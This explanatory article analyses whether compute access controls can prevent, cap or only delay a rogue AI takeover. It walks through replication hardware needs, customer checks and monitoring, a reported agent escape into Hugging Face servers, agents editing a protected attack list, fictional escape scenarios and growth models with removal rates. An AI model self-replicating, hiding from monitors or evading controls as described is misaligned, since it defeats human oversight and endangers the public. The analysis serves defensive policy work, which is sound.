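# Can Compute Access Controls Prevent an AI Takeover, or Only Buy Time?

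## What are compute access controls, and why would a rogue AI need compute?

Compute access controls are measures that cloud providers, data centers or governments use to decide who may use large amounts of computing power, and to cut users off. Compute here means the processors, memory and electricity needed to train or run an AI model. Governments first became interested in compute as a way to regulate AI development because the strongest models take enormous numbers of specialised chips to build, and officials can count and withhold chips far more easily than ideas or data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual argument for controlling compute, which is that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

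The same controls might also defend against AI systems that nobody supervises any longer. In the scenario that worries researchers, such a system rents, steals or hijacks computers, runs copies of itself on them, and uses the copies to get more computers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include agent populations that replicate and capture shared infrastructure among the failures they examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Copies cannot run without computers, so whoever controls access to computers might be able to stop the process, or at least slow it. How well this would work depends on what a copy needs to run.

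### What counts as a rogue AI population

A rogue AI population consists of copies of an AI system that run, obtain resources and multiply without any person's authority. Motive doesn't matter under this definition. If a criminal releases AI-driven malware, it is a dangerous tool while he can still call it off, and it becomes a rogue population if he loses that ability and it keeps spreading.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some researchers object to calling such agents "rogue". Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured test environment. He may well be right, but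 this makes little difference to compute controls. An unauthorised copy needs the same hardware whether it is following its own goal or a garbled version of someone's instructions, and it stops running when that hardware is shut off.

As of mid-November 2026, no self-sustaining rogue AI population is publicly known. The July break-in is probably the nearest case, but it falls well short. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes exposed credentials, code that the agents ran on dozens of servers, and evaluation data that they copied into a public dataset, but no model that copied itself onto outside machines and kept running there. In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps of replication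 but make mistakes when they have to do them in sequence. Stronger models have completed the sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman think small models could match them by the end of the year.

Some rumours go further than this evidence supports. When flights, banks and Microsoft's email failed within days of each other in November, Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, passed on an unnamed contact's theory that "super intelligence" might be contributing. He offered no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), and investigators and the companies pointed to separate technical faults, including a router installation at an aviation radio facility.

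A small, careful population of rogue AIs could exist without anyone having noticed it, but it would have to hide a lot of network traffic. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic researchers expect an AI worm to be noticed because it would send files of several gigabytes to each newly infected device.

### Why every running copy takes up hardware

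Those files are large because of what a language model is: a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, which training fixes and which stay as they are unless someone trains the model further. Inference means running the trained model. For every token (a word or a piece of one) the processors have to work through those numbers, or a large selection of them, so the whole list must sit in memory within quick reach. The memory requirement is one multiplication:

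memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At one byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 30 GB of memory, which a good desktop computer can supply. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 10 TB. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center processor, has 80 GB of memory, so one copy of the larger model requires at least 125 H100s just to hold its parameters.

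Both figures depend on the number format. Using two bytes per parameter, a common format for released weights, doubles them, while compressing to half a byte halves them with some loss of quality. Both are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for a working record of the text it is processing, which grows with the text's length.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who doubts that an AI takeover of the internet is near, told the Associated Press that today's strongest models "require massive data centers just to run them". A single copy needs less than that. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but even a model with 10 trillion parameters would fill only a few racks of equipment. Massive data centers are needed to train models and to serve millions of customers at once. Thickstun's point applies better to many copies, since a thousand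 loaded separately would take 125,000 processors. Even that figure somewhat overstates the need, because one loaded set of weights can serve many conversations at once, as it does in commercial services. A rogue system could run dozens of agents on hardware that holds the weights once, but each extra agent would still take processor time and working memory, which limits the saving.

Splitting a model across many weak machines doesn't reduce the total computing resources it needs. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers ran a 25-billion-parameter model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. At one byte per parameter, each box would have to hold some 1.7 GB of the weights, and all 15 together make one copy. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), Michael Bailey, who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices) at Georgia Tech,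 calls "self-replicating" somewhat of a misnomer for such an arrangement. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small coordinating program on most machines, with instructions coming from elsewhere in the network. Even if all 15,000 boxes in a botnet ran parts of the model, they would make only 1,000 copies, so a reported count of infected devices could overstate the number of copies many times over.

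A system that hosts no AI model itself still needs hardware somewhere. TechRadar mentions a variant that steals people's credentials for commercial AI services and runs its reasoning on those services. It then uses memory and processors that belong to the AI company, which is well placed to close the account.

### Training, running and storing

Most proposals for controlling compute concern training, but a rogue population that already has its weights can grow on inference alone. Running a copy takes far less compute than training a model. By the usual rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 60 billion operations for the 30-billion-parameter model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A single copy writing 100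 tokens a second would need more than 50,000 years to use that many, so a threshold of this kind would not catch it.

Training a model also draws far more power than running one copy of a model. Ansari cites roughly 3,600 kWh a day for training BLOOM, an open language model, which is a steady load of 150 kW. One H100 running a 30-billion-parameter model draws less than a kilowatt.

A rogue system would need training mainly to change itself. Bailey notes that ordinary worms can alter their signature and behavior to escape detection, but an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same, a step Anthropic did not attempt.

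Storing a model's weights takes far less hardware than running the model. Thirty gigabytes of weights fit on a memory card and 10 TB fit on one large hard drive, and keeping them there costs almost nothing. But stored weights can't do anything until they are run. A running copy takes up memory, draws power continuously, and leaves traces in bills or network logs that defenders can find.

Cheap storage makes a rogue AI harder to eradicate, because defenders must shut down every running copy and also prevent stored copies from starting again. They cannot realistically delete every stored copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, copy and run. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm does not even need to carry its weights, because it can download them again from a public hub. Preventing a restart therefore depends on keeping stored copies away from any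 machine that could run them.

### The main controls

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in work for the UK AI Security Institute, break autonomous replication into four tasks: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, copying the model onto compute, and staying there for long periods. The available controls interfere with these tasks at different points.

Know-your-customer checks make compute harder to rent because the provider establishes, before or during the service, who the customer is, who owns the company behind the account and what the compute is for. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, describes a case such checks should catch, in which an AI system contacts a cloud provider, finds a way to pay, and then runs on hardware where its developer can no longer unplug it.

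Aguirre also considers a case in which the people paying for the account do not know that the AI is using it. An identity check would find nothing because the customer is genuine, so the provider has to notice the use itself, which is called usage monitoring. Providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic for billing, and Ansari rates usage monitoring as deployable today. Software that works from such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their workload. A rogue copy may well be even harder to spot, because it would be running inference, as many honest customers do.

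A provider that becomes suspicious of a customer can suspend the account, which ends the rental and stops the AI copies running on it. Suspension works quickly, but only on that provider's machines. Ansari observes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its use over several others, or over several jurisdictions.

Data-center security covers the physical and network defences that keep outsiders from using processors they have not rented. These defences also protect a developer's model weights from theft, and a closed model's escape would have to begin with that theft.

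Chip tracking and remote disablement work on the hardware itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips, checks on chips' locations after sale, and hardware that shuts down large clusters, remotely or automatically, once they pass a set threshold. Much of this does not exist yet. For chips that meter their own operations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough are in use. Al Ramiah and colleagues also designed their scheme to stop training runs, so a shutdown triggered at the scale of a cluster would not affect a 30 GB copy of a model on a single chip.

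### Preventing, capping or delaying a takeover

A takeover here means a lasting loss of people's ability to correct or remove the AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues place "permanent loss of human control" at the extreme end of the risks they list. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe, but it would not count as a takeover if people cleared the botnet after two years.

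Whether a rogue population could get that far depends on how capable each copy is and how many copies there are. The danger threshold is the population size at which a rogue AI of a given capability could do catastrophic harm or take over. It may be only a handful of copies for a very capable model, while a weak model may need millions or be unable to do so with any number of copies.

A control prevents a takeover if the population of AI copies never reaches that threshold. This happens if the AI never gains access to outside compute, or if defenders shut copies down faster than new ones start. Whether defenders can do so depends on two rates. The acquisition rate is the number of new copies each running copy adds per day by obtaining more compute. The removal rate is the share of running copies that defenders find and shut down per day.

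A cap achieves less. The population survives, but it can run only as many copies as the compute within its reach allows. That number is its compute ceiling. People are safe from takeover as long as the ceiling stays below the danger threshold. Somebody has to keep checking that it does, because a more capable model lowers the threshold.

With delay, the population still reaches the threshold, but later. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double within days. A population of 100 that doubles every five days passes 100,000 after about 50 days, and a control that lengthens the doubling time to ten days delays this by another 50 days. The value of those 50 days depends on response capacity (the ability of governments and companies to recognise, attribute and act against a rogue AI population) and on whether anyone increases that capacity in the meantime.

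The same measure can have any of these effects, depending on the AI. An identity check that permanently stops a less capable system from renting compute might delay a more capable one by a week, while it finds a person willing to open the account.

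## Who expects compute limits to stop rogue AI, and who expects only delay?

Hardly anyone who has written about rogue AI expects compute limits to stop it at every level of capability. Some expect a shortage of compute to keep a population of rogue AIs small and technologically behind, at least until AI far surpasses people. Others think the population would survive on whatever compute it could get and become dangerous later. AI safety researchers have debated this publicly since 2024, mostly as a question about "autonomous replication and adaptation", an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles.

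### An AI that pays its own rent

The pessimistic case assumes an AI that can earn money. Suppose one copy runs on one processor that rents for $1 an hour. If the copy earns less than that, it runs out of money and stops. If it earns $1.50, it saves 50 cents an hour, and after two weeks it has $168, enough to rent a second processor for a week while a new copy finds its own work. Both copies then save, and the population doubles every two weeks for as long as work and processors remain available at those prices. A larger model has to earn more. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs 125 processors, which cost $125 an hour at the same rent, although several agents could share them and split the cost.

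Pessimists expect this growth to stop eventually, as paying work and easily rented processors run short. They worry that the remaining AIs would be very hard to get rid of, like a virus that has become endemic. Restarting every machine at the big cloud providers would miss the weights stored on home computers and file-sharing networks, and any one of those copies could start the population again. Shutting down the internet might miss them too, and it would cut the supply chains that feed cities.

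Pessimists also expect natural selection to favour capable, self-preserving AIs, because copies that hide well, resist shutdown and gather resources leave more descendants, whatever their original instructions were. They expect this to eventually push the population towards a takeover. One of them put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% once AIs can hide successfully and resist shutdown, but doubted that the first such AIs would get that far.

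Selection is the most doubtful part of the case. It needs differences that copies inherit, but copies of a model with fixed weights can differ only in the software around the model, such as its instructions, tools and stored notes. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, considers agents that copy only this outer layer and leave the weights behind. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm driven by a language model and let it spread through a test network. Its code and tools stayed the same from one generation to the next, as the online post *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* points out, although some agents tried to edit a protected list of machines they were not allowed to attack. The post's author thinks that a worm designed to change itself as it copies would produce the inherited differences that selection needs, but knew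 of no one trying this.

At least one pessimist concedes that selection is very slow compared with deliberate design. Faster change could come from people working on open-weight models, since rogue AIs can also use every advance in compressing a model or splitting it across machines.

Epiphanie Gedeon, who took part in the debate, sees the main disagreement as whether a rogue AI's abilities and ambitions would level off or grow exponentially. Gedeon can imagine many cases in which the AI stagnates, but people may find out whether it does only after release, when shutting it down has become extremely difficult. Gedeon also thinks identity checks at every cloud provider would be feasible and would greatly slow a rogue AI's first steps. On this view, compute controls are a worthwhile way to delay the problem.

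### Why sceptics expect rogue AIs to fall behind

Sceptics accept that an AI might copy itself but doubt that it would matter much. They expect rogue copies to operate at the fringes of society, evading efforts to find them and shut them down. A population of copies spending millions of dollars on compute would resemble a large criminal organisation, which police, banks and cloud providers have many ways to notice. Additional copies would provide more labour but also leave more to detect.

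The same sceptics think it would be hard to stop an AI from committing fraud, but relatively easy to stop it from spending the proceeds on compute. Their case therefore depends heavily on controls at the point of sale. If those controls are as unreliable as pessimists think, much of the sceptical case has to depend on the AI's slow progress instead.

Sceptics have a good argument that a rogue AI can stay dangerous only by improving as fast as the leading AI companies do, with far less compute. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while the finished model runs on a single cluster of only a few. A population of rogue AIs could therefore have enough hardware to run a great many copies and still be unable to train a competitive successor. One sceptic compared rogue AIs to North Korea's weapons program in a world where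 the United States and China are racing to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. The program could cause trouble, but it would fall further behind every year.

One answer is that a population of rogue AIs doesn't have to train its own successor. It could steal a better model, or download one when a company releases the weights, and run it with the accounts, money and machines it already has. It would then trail the leading companies by as much as open models usually do, however little compute it had for training.

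If governments halted frontier training because new models had become too dangerous, rogue AIs could use the pause to catch up. Sceptics reply that a world able to enforce a pause could easily restrict rogue AIs too, but a pause seems easier to enforce. Large training projects need thousands of chips and human employees, and inspectors can look for both, whereas a rogue AI can keep running without either. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models because restricting all the hardware that could run one is "a substantially harder task". One participant in the debate guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to succeed.

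In 2026 sceptics restated their case in response to news of AI worms, and put more weight on defence. They argued that processors able to run the strongest models have become so valuable that their owners have good reason to notice a theft, that a company can switch off and reset a hijacked data center, and that defenders have better models than attackers. One sceptic forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the world's inference compute. One percent of every million processors is 10,000, enough to run 80 separate copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model or at least 10,000 copies of a 30-billion-parameter one. Whether that would be tolerable depends on what each copy can do.

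The forecast also assumes that AI companies secure their own hardware and may use their best models for defence. July's break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt the first assumption, because the agents escaped from a test environment at one of the world's richest AI companies.

Sceptics also say that researchers began testing for self-replication because it is easy to measure and tends to come with other dangerous abilities, and that people then mistook the test for the main danger. AI companies did adopt it as a test. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies tracked autonomous replication as a capability requiring safeguards. This history explains some of the attention to self-replication, but it is not evidence about whether a rogue AI population could survive.

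### Small, and still there

Some people take a middle view and expect rogue AIs to be weak but persistent. They think governments and companies could shut rogue AIs out of most of the world's processors, and that this exclusion would tighten as manufacturers and governments handled newer and better chips more carefully. But they think that in a world much like today's, even a determined effort might fail to remove roughly human-level rogue AIs completely.

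Many processors are already in private hands or available from sellers who ask few questions, and some countries might keep their rules lax to attract business. A population of rogue AIs could also divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own accounts and security habits, so finding one would not expose the rest. Governments have found it very difficult to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks completely, even with enormous resources. Very large models might survive this way too, since a rough calculation in the same discussion suggested that one could just about run when split across ordinary rented servers.

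The middle position describes a cap, in the terms used earlier, because the compute ceiling falls a long way but stays above zero. Its author expressly did not claim that rogue AIs could get even 5% of all processors, that their survival skills would make them capable of a takeover, or that they should be anyone's main worry. Rogue AIs could persist without taking over, as email spam has through decades of countermeasures.

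Rogue copies that survive enforcement matter more if they can later run a stronger model. A thousand copies that are harmless today could become dangerous without more processors if they switch to a newer, more capable model of the same size. The middle position is convincing about what enforcement can do to a population whose ability stays fixed, but it is less reassuring over ten years of AI progress.

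All of this assumes that people are trying to remove the rogue AIs. One participant put the chance of a very cautious response, in which people hunt down every autonomous AI, at only about 60%. Copies that paid their bills and behaved like small companies might meet little opposition, and the participant knew of no law in any country against an autonomous AI merely existing.

### How the answer changes with capability

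As a rogue AI becomes more capable, it usually needs more hardware, of a kind that fewer people own, which makes it easier to keep off that hardware. But it also becomes better at evading whoever is trying to keep it off.

An AI weaker than human experts is bad at evasion. It may fail to earn enough to pay for its compute, or be caught by the first provider that checks its account. Even pessimists think people could stop early rogue AIs that became too disruptive. *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), a paper on using public information to detect loss of control, judged that agents could not yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. It also expected early attempts to gather power to leave obvious traces, though a more capable agent might pace its activity and look like a legitimate user.

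Weak models have the advantage of fitting on ordinary computers, and customer checks can't keep an AI off a hijacked desktop because it isn't buying compute from a provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that each generation of models brings replication closer to cheap hardware, and that containment will become much harder once models can replicate there. So the controls would probably stop a weak AI from renting compute but do little to stop it from stealing compute. The world is fairly safe from weak AIs mainly because a weak copy can't do very much. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* gave such worms an 80% chance of appearing in the wild by the end of 2027. The commenter thought they might cause significant financial losses, though perhaps not much more than conventional attacks do, and saw no threat to humanity's survival.

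The three positions disagree about AI at roughly human level. An AI this capable could hold down remote work and persuade someone to open an account for it. If it is a frontier model, it also needs specialised equipment, and much more of it, and has to steal or recreate its own weights before it can start. Compute controls probably achieve the most here, because the AI depends on hardware whose owners can refuse it, and it can't count on fooling all of them. A pessimist and a sceptic might predict the same small, harried population of copies for the first months or years, but disagree about what it would become. *Signals in the Noise* points to one way the situation could get worse, in which an agent with more compute becomes more capable and uses that capability to get more compute. A low cap on compute would interrupt this loop as well as limit the number of copies.

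The sceptics acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and agree that its escape would be terrible. Each obstacle they describe relies on people, such as fraud investigators, bank compliance officers or engineers who watch network traffic, and a superintelligence could be expected to beat them all. It might also not need to match anyone's progress, if it could already take over with the abilities it had when it escaped. It would still need processors, so cutting it off from all of them would stop it, but people would have to do this against an opponent that plans better than they do and could recruit human helpers.

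Barnett's position also depends on how capable the AI is. He allows that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. But he thinks a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down, and that the release of autonomous models is almost impossible to reverse. Even electromagnetic pulses, which would wreck electronics over a wide area, might leave shielded data centers running.

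Nobody has measured where the line between these cases is. The sceptics' argument covers AIs up to "slightly superhuman", a threshold that is hard to apply to a system that hacks better than almost any person but runs a business worse than most. Its skill at hacking and deception probably matters more for obtaining compute than its average ability does.

### AIs that stay inside the laboratory

Sceptics also rank escaped AIs low among their worries because AI companies will be deliberately running millions of copies of their own models, while rogue copies struggle to keep running at all. Some of the companies' copies will do sensitive work, such as developing the next model. If the companies' copies have harmful goals, they already have more compute than an escaped AI could rent.

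Customer checks can't catch an AI working inside a company, because it never has to become a customer. The company owns the processors or has rented them in its own name, and the AI sends its jobs to them with valid credentials. If the processors are rented and the AI slips an unauthorised job in among thousands of ordinary ones, the cloud provider sees a long-standing customer using what it has paid for. Suspending the account would stop the job but also everything else the company runs on it, so a provider would want very good evidence first. In practice, the company's own staff have to notice the job.

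This route is also open to an AI that lacks the skill to hide from the police for a month. Such an AI might still do serious damage with the access its developer had given it.

The objection applies more to checks on customers than to some other controls on compute. Barnett describes a system in which governments would require large clusters of chips to be kept in monitored data centers, with mechanisms on the hardware to verify that nobody uses them for prohibited training. If a company had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, he would have governments monitor what the company runs as well. Someone outside the company could then at least see the unauthorised job. He says these monitoring mechanisms must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before anyone could rely on them.

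### What the escape scenarios assume

Several writers have described in fiction how an AI might escape. The story most relevant to compute controls is Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025). It branches off from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which an American and a Chinese company race towards superintelligence. Four other stories are useful for comparison.

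| Rogue AI | Do people notice the escape? | How does it become more capable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| U3 | No | A copy still inside the AI company keeps improving on the company's hardware | Engineered pandemics, then defeat of the surviving humans within about 18 months of its training |
| ALICE | Yes, immediately | The story does not cover this | Attacks on infrastructure, and a call to the US president within days |
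| Clippy | No | It trains itself on a vast amount of captured compute | Human extinction within a month |
| Several weak AIs | Yes | Very little, because data and compute shortages slow all AI progress | Governments nationalise computing infrastructure, and the rogue AIs remain a side issue |
| Ånestrand's Agent-4 | Yes | It spreads across infrastructure and builds a successor, Agent-5 | A negotiated settlement that gives Agent-5 territory in space |

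Clippy wins because the story gives it almost unlimited compute. It raises money with a cryptocurrency scheme, gets past identity checks easily, and uses a single software flaw to take over a billion devices. It can then train on those devices, which removes the compute shortage that sceptics expect to hold back a rogue AI. If it couldn't train on them, Clippy would still be a formidable hacker but would have no obvious way to become a superintelligence.

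U3 doesn't need to win that contest. Its most important work happens on its developer's own processors, so no customer check could have prevented the outcome. In both stories, the AI also has advanced robots by the time it moves against people, which removes another obstacle. In the story about weak AIs, the author assumes compute is scarce, so rogue AI turns out to be a minor problem.

Ånestrand pays the most attention to customer checks, and in his scenario they fail. A cloud provider notices several accounts paying in cryptocurrency and running extremely large workloads, and realises that the customer may be a powerful AI called Agent-2. Reporting it would probably mean confiscation without compensation, so someone at the provider copies the AI's weights and sells access to them instead. Agent-2 then replaces most of the weaker rogue AIs, and the population grows from about 100,000 copies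 to about a million.

Governments respond by requiring very thorough checks, which providers oppose because they profit from these customers. The checks hinder rogue AIs, but many still get around them by hacking or by paying, deceiving or coercing people into helping. Much later, the United States and China start to replace the world's hardware with secure chips that shut rogue AIs out. By then they also have an aligned superintelligence on their side, so readers can't tell from the story whether the chips alone would have been enough.

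These scenarios show which assumptions would have to change for the ending to change, but they aren't evidence about what a real rogue AI would do, because each author chose how good the AI is at hacking and how well people respond. Ånestrand's timeline does include dates that readers can check. In it, the first rogue AIs spread in mid-2026, and about 100,000 are running by November of that year. No self-sustaining population is publicly known so far, so his starting date looks too early, but nobody has yet been able to see how well customer checks work against one.

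## When does a control delay a rogue population, cap it or end it?

Nobody has data on a real rogue AI population, so the best way to compare controls is with a simple model of growth. In this model, a control that only slows growth delays the population, but the same control can end it if defenders are also removing copies. Every growth rate, removal rate, starting size, ceiling and danger threshold in the AI examples is invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

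The model is one equation:

dN/dt = (r − d)N

N is the number of running copies, dN/dt is the net change in N per day, r is the acquisition rate and d is the removal rate. With r at 3% and d at 1%, a population of 100 adds three copies a day and loses one.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use an equation of the same form but break the rates into smaller parts. Their acquisition rate depends on how often an attempt to obtain resources succeeds, how many copies each success adds and how long an attempt takes. Their losses include copies that defenders find and copies that run out of compute budget or lose their access. They count an AI system only if it can help add others, so moving a copy to another machine doesn't increase N. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) instead counts fixed amounts of compute, so a large model counts as several instances.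 This better measures how much hardware a mixed population uses, but the growth equation works with either count.

### Slower growth without removal

If nobody removes any copies, the population doubles every 0.693/r days. Suppose it starts at 10 copies and the danger threshold is 100,000. Reaching the threshold takes 13.3 doublings, or 399 days if the population doubles every 30 days. A control that halves the growth rate r, perhaps by making each new account twice as hard to open, raises the doubling time to 60 days. The population then needs 797 days, so the control delays it by about 399 days.

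Halving the acquisition rate always doubles the wait, so the control gains the least time against the fastest-growing population. In the earlier example, the population doubled every five days, so the control gained only 50 days.

Starting with 100 copies instead of 10 shortens the 399 days by only 100, or 3.3 doublings. Raising the threshold tenfold adds 100 days. People who disagree tenfold about how many copies would be dangerous may therefore disagree by only a few months about when a fast-growing population would reach a dangerous size.

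Research on ordinary computer worms reaches the same conclusion about slowing them down. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) states that the time a worm needs to infect a given share of vulnerable machines is inversely proportional to how fast it scans for them, so limiting the scanning gives administrators more time to act. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) discuss throttling, in which each computer limits how often it contacts machines it has not contacted before. If everyone adopted it, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, but its growth would still be exponential.

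### Why removal changes the result

The control lengthens the population's doubling time from 30 days to 60, which lowers the acquisition rate from 2.31% a day to 1.16%. Suppose defenders also shut down 1.5% of running copies each day. The population then grows by 0.81% a day without the control and shrinks by 0.34% a day with it. The control only delays growth when nobody removes copies, but combined with these shutdowns it eradicates the population, provided that no stored copies start again.

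A rogue population shrinks if defenders find and shut down copies faster than the copies make new ones. Without the control, the number of copies grows by 2.31% a day before removals, so each copy takes an average of 43 days to make another. The control lengthens this to 87 days. If defenders remove 1.5% of copies a day, a copy runs for 67 days on average. In that time it makes 1.54 new copies without the control, so the population grows, but only 0.77 with the control, so the population shrinks.

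Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, and an outbreak can sustain itself only if the number is above one. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* applies the idea to computers that defenders patch or disconnect. The infection reaches a sizeable share of the network if the number is above one, and almost none of it if the number is below one. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) found the same threshold in their models at IBM, which compared a virus's "birth rate" with its "death rate". When they set the birth rate 10% below the death rate in a simulated network of 100 machines, the virus infected a few machines and then died out.

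Access controls and removal therefore strengthen each other. The table shows the effect of the same control at several removal rates, again with 10 starting copies and a threshold of 100,000.

| Copies removed per day | Days to threshold without the control | Days to threshold with the control | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 399 | 797 | 399 |
| 0.5% | 509 | 1,406 | 897 |
| 1% | 703 | 5,933 | 5,230 |
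| 1.5% | 1,136 | Never; the population shrinks | No limit |
| 2.5% | Never; the population shrinks | Never; it shrinks faster | Not applicable |

Removing 1% a day is too slow to end the population with or without the control, but it makes the control's delay about 13 times as long. The figure of 5,933 days is not a literal forecast, since neither rate would stay the same for 16 years. The calculation shows that judging an access control by its effect on a population from which nothing is being removed can badly understate the control's value. It can also overstate the value of removal alone, which at 1.5% a day leaves the uncontrolled population growing.

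Removal also means that access controls can stop growth without being perfect. They must block at least 1 − d/r of new acquisitions, where d is the removal rate and r is the acquisition rate without the control. With no removal, this share is 100%. It falls to 78% if defenders remove 0.5% of copies a day, and to 35% if they remove 1.5%. *The Opportunistic Transmission of Wireless Worms between Mobile Devices* (2008) models worms that jump between phones and laptops over short-range radio, and its model has a similar threshold. Below a certain density of devices, no epidemic is possible, even though some devices remain within reach. This critical density is higher when each contact is less likely to pass on the worm.

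Moore and colleagues simulated defences against Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in July 2001, and found a sharp threshold between stopping the worm and only slowing it. An infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, it took just under 20 minutes on average to find one. The simulated defenders shared a list of infected machines, and everyone else blocked all traffic from them. If a machine was listed within 20 minutes of infection, the worm could not spread. With any longer delay, the worm eventually reached every vulnerable machine.

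If removal is only slightly faster than acquisition, the population takes a long time to die out. At a decline of 0.34% a day, 10 copies take 668 days to fall to an average of one. Doubling the removal rate to 3% a day cuts this to 125 days. Defenders would be unwise to stop once removal barely exceeds acquisition, because a small rise in the acquisition rate could make the population grow again.

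Chance also matters when there are only a few copies. In the standard version of this model with random events, if a single copy acquires at 2.31% and faces removal at 1.5%, its whole line still has a 65% chance of dying out. With 10 independent copies, the chance that all 10 lines die out is about 1%. Removal is therefore most useful in the first weeks, when the population is still small enough to die out by chance.

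Removal also has to continue. If defenders shut down 90% of copies once and then stop looking, the population needs 3.3 doublings to recover, a delay of about 100 days at a 30-day doubling time. White and colleagues saw a similar temporary drop in virus reports in 1992, after fear of the Michelangelo virus led a very large number of people to check their computers within a few days.

### Adding a compute ceiling

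So far the equation has assumed that the population never runs short of compute. With a compute ceiling, K, it becomes:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − dN

The term in brackets is the share of reachable compute that is still free. It is close to one while the population is small, so growth begins almost as fast as before, and it falls to zero as the population approaches K. Without removal, the population ends up at K. With removal, it settles at the lower level where copies start as fast as defenders remove them:

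plateau = K(1 − d/r)

If d is greater than r, the population dies out instead of reaching a plateau. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses an equation of this form for attacks that spread between AI agents. Those attacks level off before reaching every agent.

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 copies and defenders remove 1% of copies a day. If the acquisition rate is 2.31% a day, the population settles at 567 copies. If a control halves that rate, it settles at 134. So a control that slows acquisition can make the final population smaller without changing the ceiling.

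Removal can also make an inadequate ceiling adequate. A ceiling of 200,000 offers no protection by itself because it is above the danger threshold of 100,000. But with acquisition at 2.31% a day and removal at 1.5% a day, the population levels off at about 70,000. It stays below the threshold only while defenders keep up the removal.

Code Red's spread fits the logistic curve that this equation produces when d is zero. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the curve to the worm's traffic and found that each infected server initially compromised about 1.8 others an hour. Growth then levelled off as the worm ran out of servers to infect. When the worm became active again on August 1, the rate was about 0.7 an hour. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers having been fixed. Having fewer targets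 lowered both the acquisition rate and the ceiling, but 0.7 an hour was still fast enough for the worm to spread again.

Closing off some machines would have the same two effects on a rogue AI that finds compute by searching. An AI that rents compute with its own earnings might be largely unaffected until the remaining machines became scarce, because it can go straight to a willing seller.

A rogue population always has some ceiling, because the world has a finite number of processors, but that ceiling may be too high to matter. *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* notes that saturated bandwidth is often the only factor limiting how fast a worm spreads inside a network. Despite that limit, Slammer, the fastest worm on record at the time, infected 75,000 machines in less than half an hour in January 2003.

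### A danger threshold that falls

Better software can gradually lower the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold starts at 100,000 and halves every 180 days. It then falls while the population grows towards it.

With a falling threshold and no removal, a population that doubles every 30 days becomes dangerous at about 26,800 copies, after 342 days instead of 399. One that doubles every 60 days becomes dangerous at 10,000 copies, after 598 days instead of 797. The slower population loses more days because the threshold has longer to fall while it grows. Halving the acquisition rate therefore delays the danger by 256 days instead of 399.

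A ceiling of 1,000 copies starts at one hundredth of the threshold, but the threshold halves every 180 days. After about 1,200 days the threshold has also fallen to 1,000, and the ceiling no longer protects anyone, even if the population hasn't grown. To keep the same margin of safety, defenders would have to halve the ceiling every 180 days as well.

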